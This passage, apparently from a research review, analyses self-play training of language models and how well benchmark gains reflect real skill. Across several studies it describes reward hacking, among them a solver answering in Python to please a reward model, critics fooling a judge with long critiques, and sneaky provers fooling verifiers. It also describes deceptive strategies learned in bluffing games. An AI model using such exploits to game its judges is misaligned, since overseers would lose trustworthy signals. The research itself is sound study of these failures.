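The penalty prevented about 99% of the loss in natural English but less than half of the loss in success with people. The second figure is rough because people judged the captioning model and the game-trained speakers in separate sessions. Replacing the learning listener with a fixed one, trained beforehand on human captions, raised the penalised speaker's success with people to 75%, still slightly below the captioning model's success before it played the game.

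## Whether higher test scores show that the intended skill was learned

A player can win while using ordinary English without learning the skill its designers intended. The main evidence that self-play teaches something worthwhile is transfer, meaning better scores on tests outside the game. SPAG and SPIRAL both produced such gains. How strongly these gains indicate that the player learned the intended skill depends on which part of the training caused them and whether the tests require that skill.

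### Where SPAG's gain comes from

Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on eight benchmarks, covering dialogue, everyday physics, logic and school science, plus MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The averages are geometric means (the eighth root of the eight scores multiplied together), so a 5% relative improvement counts the same on a hard test as on an easy one.

| Version of LLaMA-2-7B | Average |
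| --- | --- |
| Original model | 49.17 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 |
| Imitation plus further instruction tuning | 51.20 |
| First round of self-play | 51.69 |
| Second round | 52.19 |
| Third round | 52.58 |

The version with further instruction tuning is a control. SPAG mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into self-play training, so the researchers also gave the imitation model those examples without any self-play. The credit due to self-play depends heavily on the comparison:

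| Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Third round and original model | 3.41 |
| Third round and imitation model | 2.36 |
| Third round and control | 1.38 |
| First round and control | 0.49 |

The last of these comparisons is the fairest, because the third-round model had trained on the instruction examples in every round of self-play. In that comparison, self-play added about half a point. The first-round model beat the control on all eight tests, but by less than one point on each, and the results include no measure of random variation.

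The later self-play rounds lack a matching control, which would be the imitation model after two and three rounds of further instruction tuning. Other runs suggest that extra tuning would not explain the whole rise. The original LLaMA-2-7B scored 48.61 after one pass over the same examples and 50.82 after two, then fell to 50.08 after three. But those runs are only a rough guide, because they began from a model that had never been trained to imitate GPT-4's games.

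No one trained a version on utterances chosen without regard to who won. If that version had improved as much, the gains would have come from practice in talking about 50,000 different words, not from the contest.

Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial rules, because two guessing games without an adversary did worse:

| Game | After imitation | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 |
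| Guess My City | 49.46 | 48.78 |
| Adversarial Taboo | 50.22 | 51.69 |

Self-play added 1.36 points in Twenty Questions, almost as much as the 1.47 it added in Adversarial Taboo. Most of the gap between those two games was already there after imitation. The games also differ in ways other than competition, and the researchers attribute the fall in Guess My City to its narrow range of topics. A cooperative version of Taboo with the same word list would have been a better comparison.

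The larger model, Baichuan-2-13B, improved from 54.21 to 56.75 on average but fell from 59.00 to 57.75 on MMLU. Self-play probably did not cause this drop, since half of it occurred during imitation training and the control's score fell further, to 57.45.

These 2024 results come from small models that are weak by current standards. They also provide little evidence about the defender's part of the game. None of the eight tests requires a model to keep up a conversation while avoiding a word it has to guess, so a defender that stalled and then worked out the word from the clues might have improved its test scores just as much.

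### What SPIRAL's larger gains show

Liu and colleagues used six mathematics tests, a graduate-level science test and a harder version of MMLU. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
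| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model. Qwen3-4B-Base still scored only 39.7 when it was trained to imitate twice as many expert games. The advantage is unlikely to be luck, because repeating the main experiment with three random seeds gave 44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation.

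Still, only base models made large gains. These models have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. They may have had less room to improve, or the games may have taught something that ordinary training also teaches.

Another experiment supports the second possibility. Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 46.0. Self-play added 10.5 points on its own, but self-play followed by the mathematics training reached only 46.5, half a point more than the mathematics training alone. Mathematics training followed by self-play reached 48.1, but no run spent the extra time on more mathematics, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the games.

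Training on different games also produced similar scores. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 41.3 after TicTacToe alone, 43.4 after Kuhn Poker and 40.0 after Simple Negotiation. Liu and colleagues propose that the games teach spatial, probabilistic and strategic skills that complement each other. But training on TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker together gave 41.3, less than Kuhn Poker alone. The similar gains from such different games suggest that much of the benefit came from something they share.

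### Counting patterns of reasoning

To find out what had transferred, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring habits in the written reasoning from 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 mathematics solutions. It then classified how often each habit appeared late in training:

| Habit | Poker | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working case by case | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
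| Spotting regularities | 35% | 45% |

The researchers interpret these figures as rates of transfer. However, working through cases is common in mathematics anyway, and similar frequencies in poker and mathematics don't show that one caused the other. The same count for the model trained directly on mathematics would help. If that model also worked case by case about 71% of the time, there would be no reason to credit poker. The researchers checked some of GPT-4.1's classifications by hand but give no error rate.

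A model can also show a habit without using it well. Liu and colleagues give a mathematics solution as an example of expected-value calculation, in which the model averages an expression over all orderings of six numbers. It finds the average of a product by multiplying the separate averages, as if the numbers were drawn independently. But each number appears only once in an ordering, so this step is invalid unless all six numbers are equal. The solution would still count towards the 28%.

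### When the written reasoning disappeared

When Liu and colleagues removed SPIRAL's separate baseline for each role, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%.

This could pass for reward hacking, but the baselines don't change which behaviour the reward favours. If b is the baseline and π(y) the probability of a reply y, subtracting b changes the average update by

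−b × Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = −b × ∇Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates and leaves their average direction alone. If the games had rewarded empty reasoning, the version with baselines would have been under the same pressure to stop writing.

The other measurements also suggest a training failure. Without baselines, the model took longer to start winning. Its gradients fluctuated widely, then fell to nearly zero after step 200, so it almost stopped learning. Liu and colleagues don't report a match between the terse model and the one that still reasoned.

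### Stratagem: rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outcome reward cannot distinguish reasoning that transfers from reasoning that does not. One poker player may bet because "King beats Queen", while another lists the possible cases and compares their expected values. If both win, both get the same reward, although only the second method is useful outside poker. The paper adds that the rules of a game never change, so shallow habits can keep winning, whereas each step in a mathematics problem creates a new situation.

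*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that models trained only on winning and losing did not reliably learn to work out hidden roles. The models improved further when training also rewarded reading and influencing other players.

Stratagem keeps SPIRAL's games and its advantage A, but has GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the reasoning. The new advantage is

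A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

The coefficient φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. GPT-4 scores the reasoning for general concepts (weighted 0.35), clear structure (0.35) and appeal to principles (0.30). A useful test is whether the argument still holds when "King" is replaced with "Option A". The other score, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the game. It combines coherence (0.40), growing depth (0.35) and adaptation to the opponent (0.25). Empty reasoning scores −1.

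Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8 and a loss −1.2:

| Reasoning | After a win | After a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract and developing (φ = 1, ψ = 1) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tied to the cards and repetitive (φ = 0, ψ = −1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The formula discourages the repetitive player even when it wins. But it punishes the abstract player more for losing, because φ magnifies losses as well as wins. If abstract play wins exactly as often as the baseline predicts, A × φ averages zero and does not push the model towards abstraction; only ψ rewards a way of reasoning regardless of the result.

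Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and reran SPIRAL with its official code. The table gives plain averages over the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used, calculated from the individual scores:

| Version | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 33.1 |
| SPIRAL, as rerun | 37.5 |
| Stratagem without ψ | 40.8 |
| Full Stratagem | 43.3 |

Stratagem clearly beats the rerun of SPIRAL. However, Liu and colleagues reported 44.5 for SPIRAL on the same base model, which is higher than the score for the full version of Stratagem. The two groups used different hardware, and Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per question on three competition tests. Still, the seven-point gap between the two SPIRAL runs is larger than most of the effects discussed here. Stratagem may have improved on SPIRAL, or it may have made up for whatever went wrong in the rerun.

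Feng and colleagues emphasise that the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, doubled from 10% to 20%. The exam has 30 questions, so this is three more correct answers. The ablation results also depend on differences of a few questions. Removing ψ leads to two fewer correct answers on AIME 2024 and three fewer on another competition test, but slightly raises the score on one of the larger tests. The ablations don't include a version with ψ but without φ, so it is unclear whether φ adds anything once the model gets credit for reasoning that develops.

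The average score also depends on the weight on ψ. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the average to 38.9, barely above the rerun of SPIRAL. If the researchers chose 0.2 because it did best on these tests, the reported gain somewhat overstates the improvement.

Five graduate students also rated reasoning from the games without knowing which model had written it. On a five-point scale for abstraction, they gave Stratagem 4.06 and SPIRAL 3.24. So the training changed how the model reasons in games, in the direction that GPT-4 had rewarded. The students did not rate its reasoning in mathematics, which this change was supposed to improve.

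### Other explanations for better scores

A model could improve on reasoning tests without learning anything particular to the game, for example by learning only how to present an answer. Stratagem prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box for both games and mathematics, so every game is practice at the format of the test. Base models have a lot to gain from this practice, since many of SPIRAL's earliest games presumably ended in an illegal or unreadable move.

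*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen2.5 base models, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes how sensitive Qwen-Math is to the wording of prompts. Part of a later gain can therefore be recovery from a poor starting format. The grading program can also affect scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of reinforcement learning's benefit on unfamiliar tests comes from answer format. It describes a grading program for multiple-choice questions that searches the rest of the text for a letter if it fails to extract one in the usual way.

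Reinforcement learning may also have general benefits that don't depend on an opponent. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The models' mathematics scores rose even though the training contained no mathematics. The researchers think the games teach basic components of reasoning. That would be real learning, but it would not support the claim that self-play works because of the competing opponent.

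The most surprising rival explanation is that the reward may hardly matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the effect disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. The review lists three competing explanations and considers the question open:

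- A technical limit on the size of updates may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.
- Stronger models may benefit from random rewards whatever family they belong to.

Memorised test questions may explain some of SPIRAL's gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of such memorisation in Qwen3-8B, though not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2. SPIRAL's biggest gains came from Qwen3 base models, and its tests include MATH-500. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since Octothinker, which belongs to the Llama family, gained 8 points.

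Liu and colleagues argue that their fixed-opponent experiments rule out game mechanics and spurious rewards as explanations for higher test scores. Training Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn Poker against Gemini left its test score almost unchanged, and training it against Mistral lowered the score to 29.6. This is good evidence that learning to play legally does not guarantee a gain. But the rewards in both experiments still depended on how the model played, so neither experiment used random rewards. The model trained against Gemini also had few early wins to learn from.

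A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model for the same number of updates on the same amount of text, changing only the reward or the task:

| Training | What it would mean if the scores rose as much as in real self-play |
| --- | --- |
| Reward every legal, readable move, whoever wins | The model mainly learned format |
| Let a coin decide who wins | The result of the game hardly mattered |
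| Reward correct answers in a single-player puzzle | The benefit comes from reinforcement learning in general |
| Play Taboo under rules that make empty replies lose | The tests cannot tell the intended skill from the shortcut |

The copies should all start from the same checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one improved more than the other. The tests should be newer than the model and use more than one answer format. Neither SPAG nor SPIRAL included the format-only or coin-toss version. The last comparison in the table is the most relevant to goal misspecification. R-Zero's test scores rose while its challenger was exploiting the reward by padding questions.

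### Whether bluffing carries over

If careful reasoning can transfer out of a game, the habit of misleading people might transfer too. Cheng and colleagues left open whether their models had learned to bluff. SPIRAL's evaluation includes Truth and Deception, a game where one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to steer the other away from it. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%.

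That rise is weak evidence that the model learned to deceive. The version trained only on TicTacToe, which involves no bluffing, reached 79.9%, and the version trained only on Kuhn Poker reached 81.6%. When versions trained on single games played each other at Truth and Deception, the one trained on Kuhn Poker did worst.

The suspicion that deception might spread rests mostly on research into other kinds of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model to give bad advice in one narrow field could make it behave badly much more broadly, including when the training used reinforcement learning. But a poker player expects to be bluffed, unlike a user who asks for help and gets bad advice. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play the hidden-role game Werewolf, calls such bluffing "fundamentally different from real-world deception",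 though as an ethical consideration rather than a measured result. Even if bad habits spread, they may be easy to remove. In the *Persona Features* experiments, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to answering the question but doesn't settle it. Agents that adapted their strategies purely to win became increasingly deceptive, and the deceptive strategies carried over to other settings better than honest ones did. However, all of those settings were competitive.

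*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on hidden-role games. The models increasingly made accusations that the game record could not refute, rather than factual claims that it could. Training past 180 steps raised their win rate in the training games from 81.1% to 85.6%, but their results in games they had not practised fell from 54.4% to 44.7%.

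The hidden players' skill at deception also looked narrow. Their win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B, apparently the opponent used in training, but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B.

Win rates cannot show whether a model that learns to bluff also becomes less honest outside games, and neither SPAG nor SPIRAL reports testing this. SPIRAL's single-game models would make a convenient comparison because they share a base model and training method, but Kuhn Poker rewards bluffing and TicTacToe does not.

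## Whether a judge removes the shortcut or becomes the new target

Win rates and test scores do not show how a player won, so designers often add a judge that scores the play itself. Feng and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in their games. A judge can remove a shortcut's advantage, but its score then becomes part of the written reward, and the player may learn to raise that score without gaining the intended skill.

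### How large a penalty has to be

In the worked example from Adversarial Taboo, a defender that stalled twice before guessing had an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.134 for one that answered properly twice. If a judge subtracts a penalty f for each evasive reply, stalling twice is worth 0.4 − 2f, which drops below 0.134 once f exceeds 0.133. Ruling out a defender that answers first and stalls second requires a slightly larger penalty, 0.14.

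A minimum penalty of 0.133 is small next to the reward of 1 for a win, but it assumes the judge catches every evasive reply. If the judge catches only a share d of them, a penalty of f averages d × f per evasive reply, which must exceed 0.133. If it catches one in four, f must exceed 0.53.

Judges also penalise honest replies by mistake. Let e be the share of proper answers that the judge wrongly marks as evasive. A defender that plans to answer twice gives 1.9 answers on average, because one game in ten ends at the first. Answering is then better than stalling only if

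0.134 − 1.9ef > 0.4 − 2df, which means f > 0.266 / (2d − 1.9e).

| Evasive replies caught | Proper answers wrongly penalised | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 53% or more | No penalty is enough |

A penalty of 1.11 would cause a new problem, because the defender would do best to skip the conversation and guess blindly on the first turn. That guess is worth −0.6, while answering properly twice would be worth about −0.71, since so many proper answers lose points.

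The catch rate can also change during training. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and the judge catches 90% of stalls, for an average penalty of 0.18. If the defender finds wordings that lower the catch rate to 60%, the average falls to 0.12 and stalling again gains the defender more than it loses. If the judge always passes one wording, as the original game's relevance judge might pass a polite request for a hint, the defender can use that wording every time, and no penalty will deter it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on replies from a player trained against it.

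### The solver that answered in Python

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a challenger and a solver. They wanted to improve a model's ability to follow instructions without giving it any instructions to practise on. Instructions have no answer key, so a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer) scores the answers. If R(q, a) is the score for answer a to question q, the two players compete over

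min over challenger, max over solver: average R(q, a).

One model plays both roles, and each round of training works like this:

1. As challenger, the model writes a batch of questions.
2. As solver, it writes several answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that question.
4. Each question's advantage is the average score over the whole batch minus the average for that question.
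5. A single update changes the shared weights for both roles, with a KL penalty for each.

If the answers to one question score 0.8 on average and the answers to another score 0.4, the batch average is 0.6. The first question gets an advantage of −0.2 and the second gets 0.2, so the challenger learns to ask more questions like the second.

A question can produce low scores because it is hard or because it makes no sense. The KL penalty was there partly to stop the challenger from writing meaningless text, but in some experiments the play still eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, the solver often ended up answering most questions in Python, even when code was clearly no help. Kuba and colleagues call this reward hacking.

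In principle, the challenger could have corrected the habit by asking questions for which Python answers scored badly. But the same reward model determines both players' rewards. If it scores code above a helpful answer for nearly every question, the challenger has no question that would make the solver return to helpful answers.

Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for quality. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange out of seven, with one point for each criterion it meets. Two criteria concern the question, such as whether the task is clear. The other five concern the answer, such as whether it is useful, well organised and in a style the user would like. If R is the average score from the reward model and Q is the average quality score, the solver earns R + Q and the challenger earns −R + Q. Their rewards add up to 2Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both players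 gain from a clear question with a good answer. The researchers found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. For comparison, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on Alpaca's instructions, then started a second round of self-play from the resulting model.

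| Training | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the data-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca's instructions | 40.9% | |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

A win rate of 40% can be an improvement here, because the original model compared with itself wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third. But it doesn't prove an improvement, because a model whose answers had merely become different would tie less often, and could win 40% of comparisons while also losing 40%.

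If we take the win rates at face value, self-play with no outside instructions did about as well as training on Alpaca. The half-point difference between self-play with and without the quality score is too small to show that the score helped. The second experiment is better evidence that it did, since self-play slightly lowered the win rate without the score and raised it by 2.2 points with the score.

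Neither experiment tests whether the quality score stops the Python exploit. Kuba and colleagues had switched to Skywork-Reward-V2 for these runs after finding that higher rewards from OpenAssistant's reward model did not lead to better AlpacaEval results. The switch alone may have removed the exploit.

GPT-4o may also favour the well-organised style that the quality score rewards. In the second experiment, the biggest gain was on a set of open-ended conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance got worse on a set of typical chatbot queries. The researchers think this is because their method steers the training questions towards a structured style.

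### A verifier that agrees with itself

SPELL trains a model to ask and answer questions about long documents, and it trains the judge too. The same model plays the questioner, the solver and a verifier, which decides whether the solver's answer means the same as the reference answer. Yang and colleagues added the verifier because their program only checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the response, so it rejects correct paraphrases.

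In SPELL, the verifier judges each answer eight times and takes a majority vote. Each judgment earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't, even when the majority is wrong. If five of the eight judgments wrongly accept an answer, SPELL's usual scaling gives each of those five an advantage of 0.77 and each of the three correct ones an advantage of −1.29, so the update makes the verifier more likely to repeat the mistake.

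If a verifier accepted every answer, its judgments would always agree, so it would earn the full reward. Because all eight judgments would score the same, the algorithm would not change them. The solver would then succeed every time, and the questioner would earn nothing for any question.

Yang and colleagues guard against this by comparing the verifier's majority with the word-for-word check and training the verifier on cases where the two agree. They measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

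| Version | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full SPELL | 47.2 |
| Verifier not trained | 46.8 |
| Verifier trained without the agreement check | 45.7 |
| No verifier | 44.0 |

Having a verifier helped, but training it on its own unchecked votes was worse than not training it. Training it with the check added only 0.4 points. The differences are small, but they fit the researchers' explanation that the verifier was learning from its own majority votes even when they were wrong.

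The check can also miss errors. If the program and the verifier both reject a correct paraphrase, their verdicts match, and the verifier trains on the error. The solver's reward is also the higher of the two verdicts, so the verifier cannot lower a reward the program has given. A solver that listed ten possible answers would pass the program's check if one of them was right. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word-for-word check with a much larger outside model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score stayed at 47.2.

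### Training the judge on known answers

Prover-verifier games train the judge with correct answers instead of its own opinion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, earns reward for writing solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier. These solutions must be correct when the prover is in the helpful role and incorrect when it is in the sneaky role.

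At the start of each round, the researchers train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier. Each new verifier's training data therefore includes the tricks that fooled the previous ones.

The verifiers did become harder to fool. Sneaky provers needed more and more training steps to find convincing errors. After the first round, none of the researchers' attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training compute). A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fifth round, and training became unstable with one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

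Kirchner and colleagues also gave people up to 45 seconds to check each solution. As a prover trained only to get the right answer improved, its solutions became harder to check and eventually almost unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax. People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

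Another version of the experiment was closer to ordinary self-play with a judge. The prover was not assigned a role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its output to train the next verifier. Accuracy generally took longer to fall this far in later rounds, so the verifiers were improving, but people became no better at judging the solutions.

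This method needs correct answers for the training problems. In Adversarial Taboo, the program has the hidden word but no record of which replies were evasive. Someone would have to label thousands of replies before a verifier could learn to recognize evasion.

### Debate as self-play

Debate is meant to help a judge that has no answer key. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and the judge chooses between them. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's errors, so honest arguments win more often than misleading ones.

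*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether training to win has this effect. The debaters, based on Llama-3-8B, argued over multiple-choice questions about short stories. They could read the whole story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts.

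The debaters first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained by debating themselves. Their reward was the judge's confidence in their side, and nobody told them which answer was correct. In a tournament between versions, the fully trained version won 67% of its debates, compared with 31% for the version trained only by imitation. The judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the same version rose by 4 percentage points.

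The researchers also trained consultants, which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultants more persuasive, raising the rate at which the judge accepted their answers from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure is less certain, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The debaters' win rates with a different judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge. For the consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained with.

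An opponent therefore seems to have discouraged tricks aimed at the judge. But the researchers found little evidence that rebuttal was the reason. They compared the judge's accuracy in four formats:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A debate | 77% |
| Speeches by two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Speeches by two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Speeches by one consultant | 68% |

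Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides, since verdicts were equally accurate when each debater gave only one speech and nobody could reply. The task also suits debate unusually well, because quotations are easy to check and the judge lacked only the text of the story. The result may not hold for a judge that cannot follow the argument.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

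*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on difficult mathematics, where the judge has to follow an argument. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution and also plays a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. The experiment uses the true answers only to measure results.

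Without a critic, training showed the classic pattern of reward hacking, in which the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

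The two-point gain is small, and the researchers consider the stability more important because, without known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy falls. Part of the delay may simply be because the solver had less training in which to learn how to fool the judge. The debate version used a learning rate four times lower and spent only about half of each batch on solutions.

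In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The experiment worked only after Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. They think fooling the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the cap can also keep the critic from explaining them fully.

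An opponent can protect a judge or exploit it, depending on which earns it more reward. If the judge gives too much weight to length, a critic can win with a long critique that finds no error, and the solver gets little reward even for correct work. Competition then reinforces the critic's shortcut, just as it reinforces stalling in Adversarial Taboo.

Other results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why the researchers artificially limited its reasoning. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy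 but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

The gap in ability between judge and players also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the solver learned to fool it sooner, though letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in skill, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

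### People and models as judges

Debate may help a human judge but not a model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. They recruited non-expert judges and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic.

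People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss. Hearing a single consultant made no significant difference. Groups did better when the researchers weighted and combined their votes, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges showed no consistent benefit. When the researchers did not give the models a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs.

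These debaters were not trained to win, so the experiment shows how judges respond to ordinary arguments, not to arguments optimised against them. Self-play needs verdicts on thousands of games, so the judge is usually a model. On this evidence, debate helps model judges less reliably than human judges.

### Paying for informative messages

Designers can also reward useful speech directly. For example, a frozen observer model can read a game of Taboo and estimate the probability of the hidden word after each message. The defender then earns a bonus proportional to how much its reply raises that estimate. Asking for another hint or repeating a clue the observer has already read earns nothing, because neither changes the estimate.

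In the worked example, proper answers beat stalling when they earn an average bonus above 0.14 each. If a typical proper answer raises the observer's estimate by 0.05, the bonus needs a weight of 2.8. At that weight, a reply that almost gives the word away, such as "vaccination" for "vaccine", could raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 and earn 2.24. That is more than the difference of 2 between winning and losing, so the defender could score higher by losing on purpose.

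Rewarding the attacker for informative clues would be worse, because good clues make stalling worthwhile. Rewarding informativeness suits games in which the speaker and listener are on the same side, as honest players are in hidden-role games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* found that rewards for reading and influencing other players helped in that setting. Such a reward has to measure how far listeners move towards the truth, because a reward for influence alone also rewards successful lies.

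### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Example | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the rules | Word limits on critiques | The designers know the shortcut, and the new rule doesn't create another |
| Add a fixed quality score | Language Self-Play | The judge stays accurate on text written to please it |
| Keep retraining the judge | Prover-verifier games | Correct answers exist for enough of the training problems |
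| Add an opposing speaker | Debate | Exposing an error persuades the judge more than inventing one |
| Reward informative messages | An observer in Taboo | The program knows the truth, and the bonus does not outweigh winning |
| Stay close to human examples | Debaters that first imitate people | The people in the examples used the intended skill |

A rule change is the easiest remedy because a program can enforce it, but the defender may find another shortcut. Suppose Taboo required every reply from the defender to name a possible answer, with the usual loss for naming the hidden word. The rule would ban "Could I have another hint?", but a defender that had already worked out "panda" could say "Is it a spoon?", which is equally safe and uninformative. A judge would then have to decide whether "spoon" was a reasonable guess.

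With human examples, designers don't have to define a good reply, but the examples can contain the same shortcut. A KL penalty does little to discourage polite hint requests. Collecting games of Taboo between people might not help either, because players who know the rules have the same reason to say little. The designers would again need a judge to select games in which the defender took risks and answered properly.

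## How to tell a shortcut from skill

Designers have to check that their chosen remedy worked, but they can't do so from the win record, and other training figures can mislead too. *Breaking the Impasse* describes self-play training on three games, one of them a negotiation over five commodities. The training reward rose while the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini model collapsed. Wins and losses cancel when a model plays itself, so the rise presumably came from the penalty of 1.5 for badly formatted moves, which doesn't cancel.

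Çağatan and Zhao could compare the reward in their grid worlds with a hidden score for the intended behavior. In one world, a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows, but the designers want it to complete laps. Small Qwen2.5 models did badly on both scores before training. After reinforcement learning, the larger of these models earned about 22 points of reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow, while their hidden score ended near 0. A program can count laps but can't directly measure how well a player converses, so word games need other tests.

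### Planting the cheats in advance

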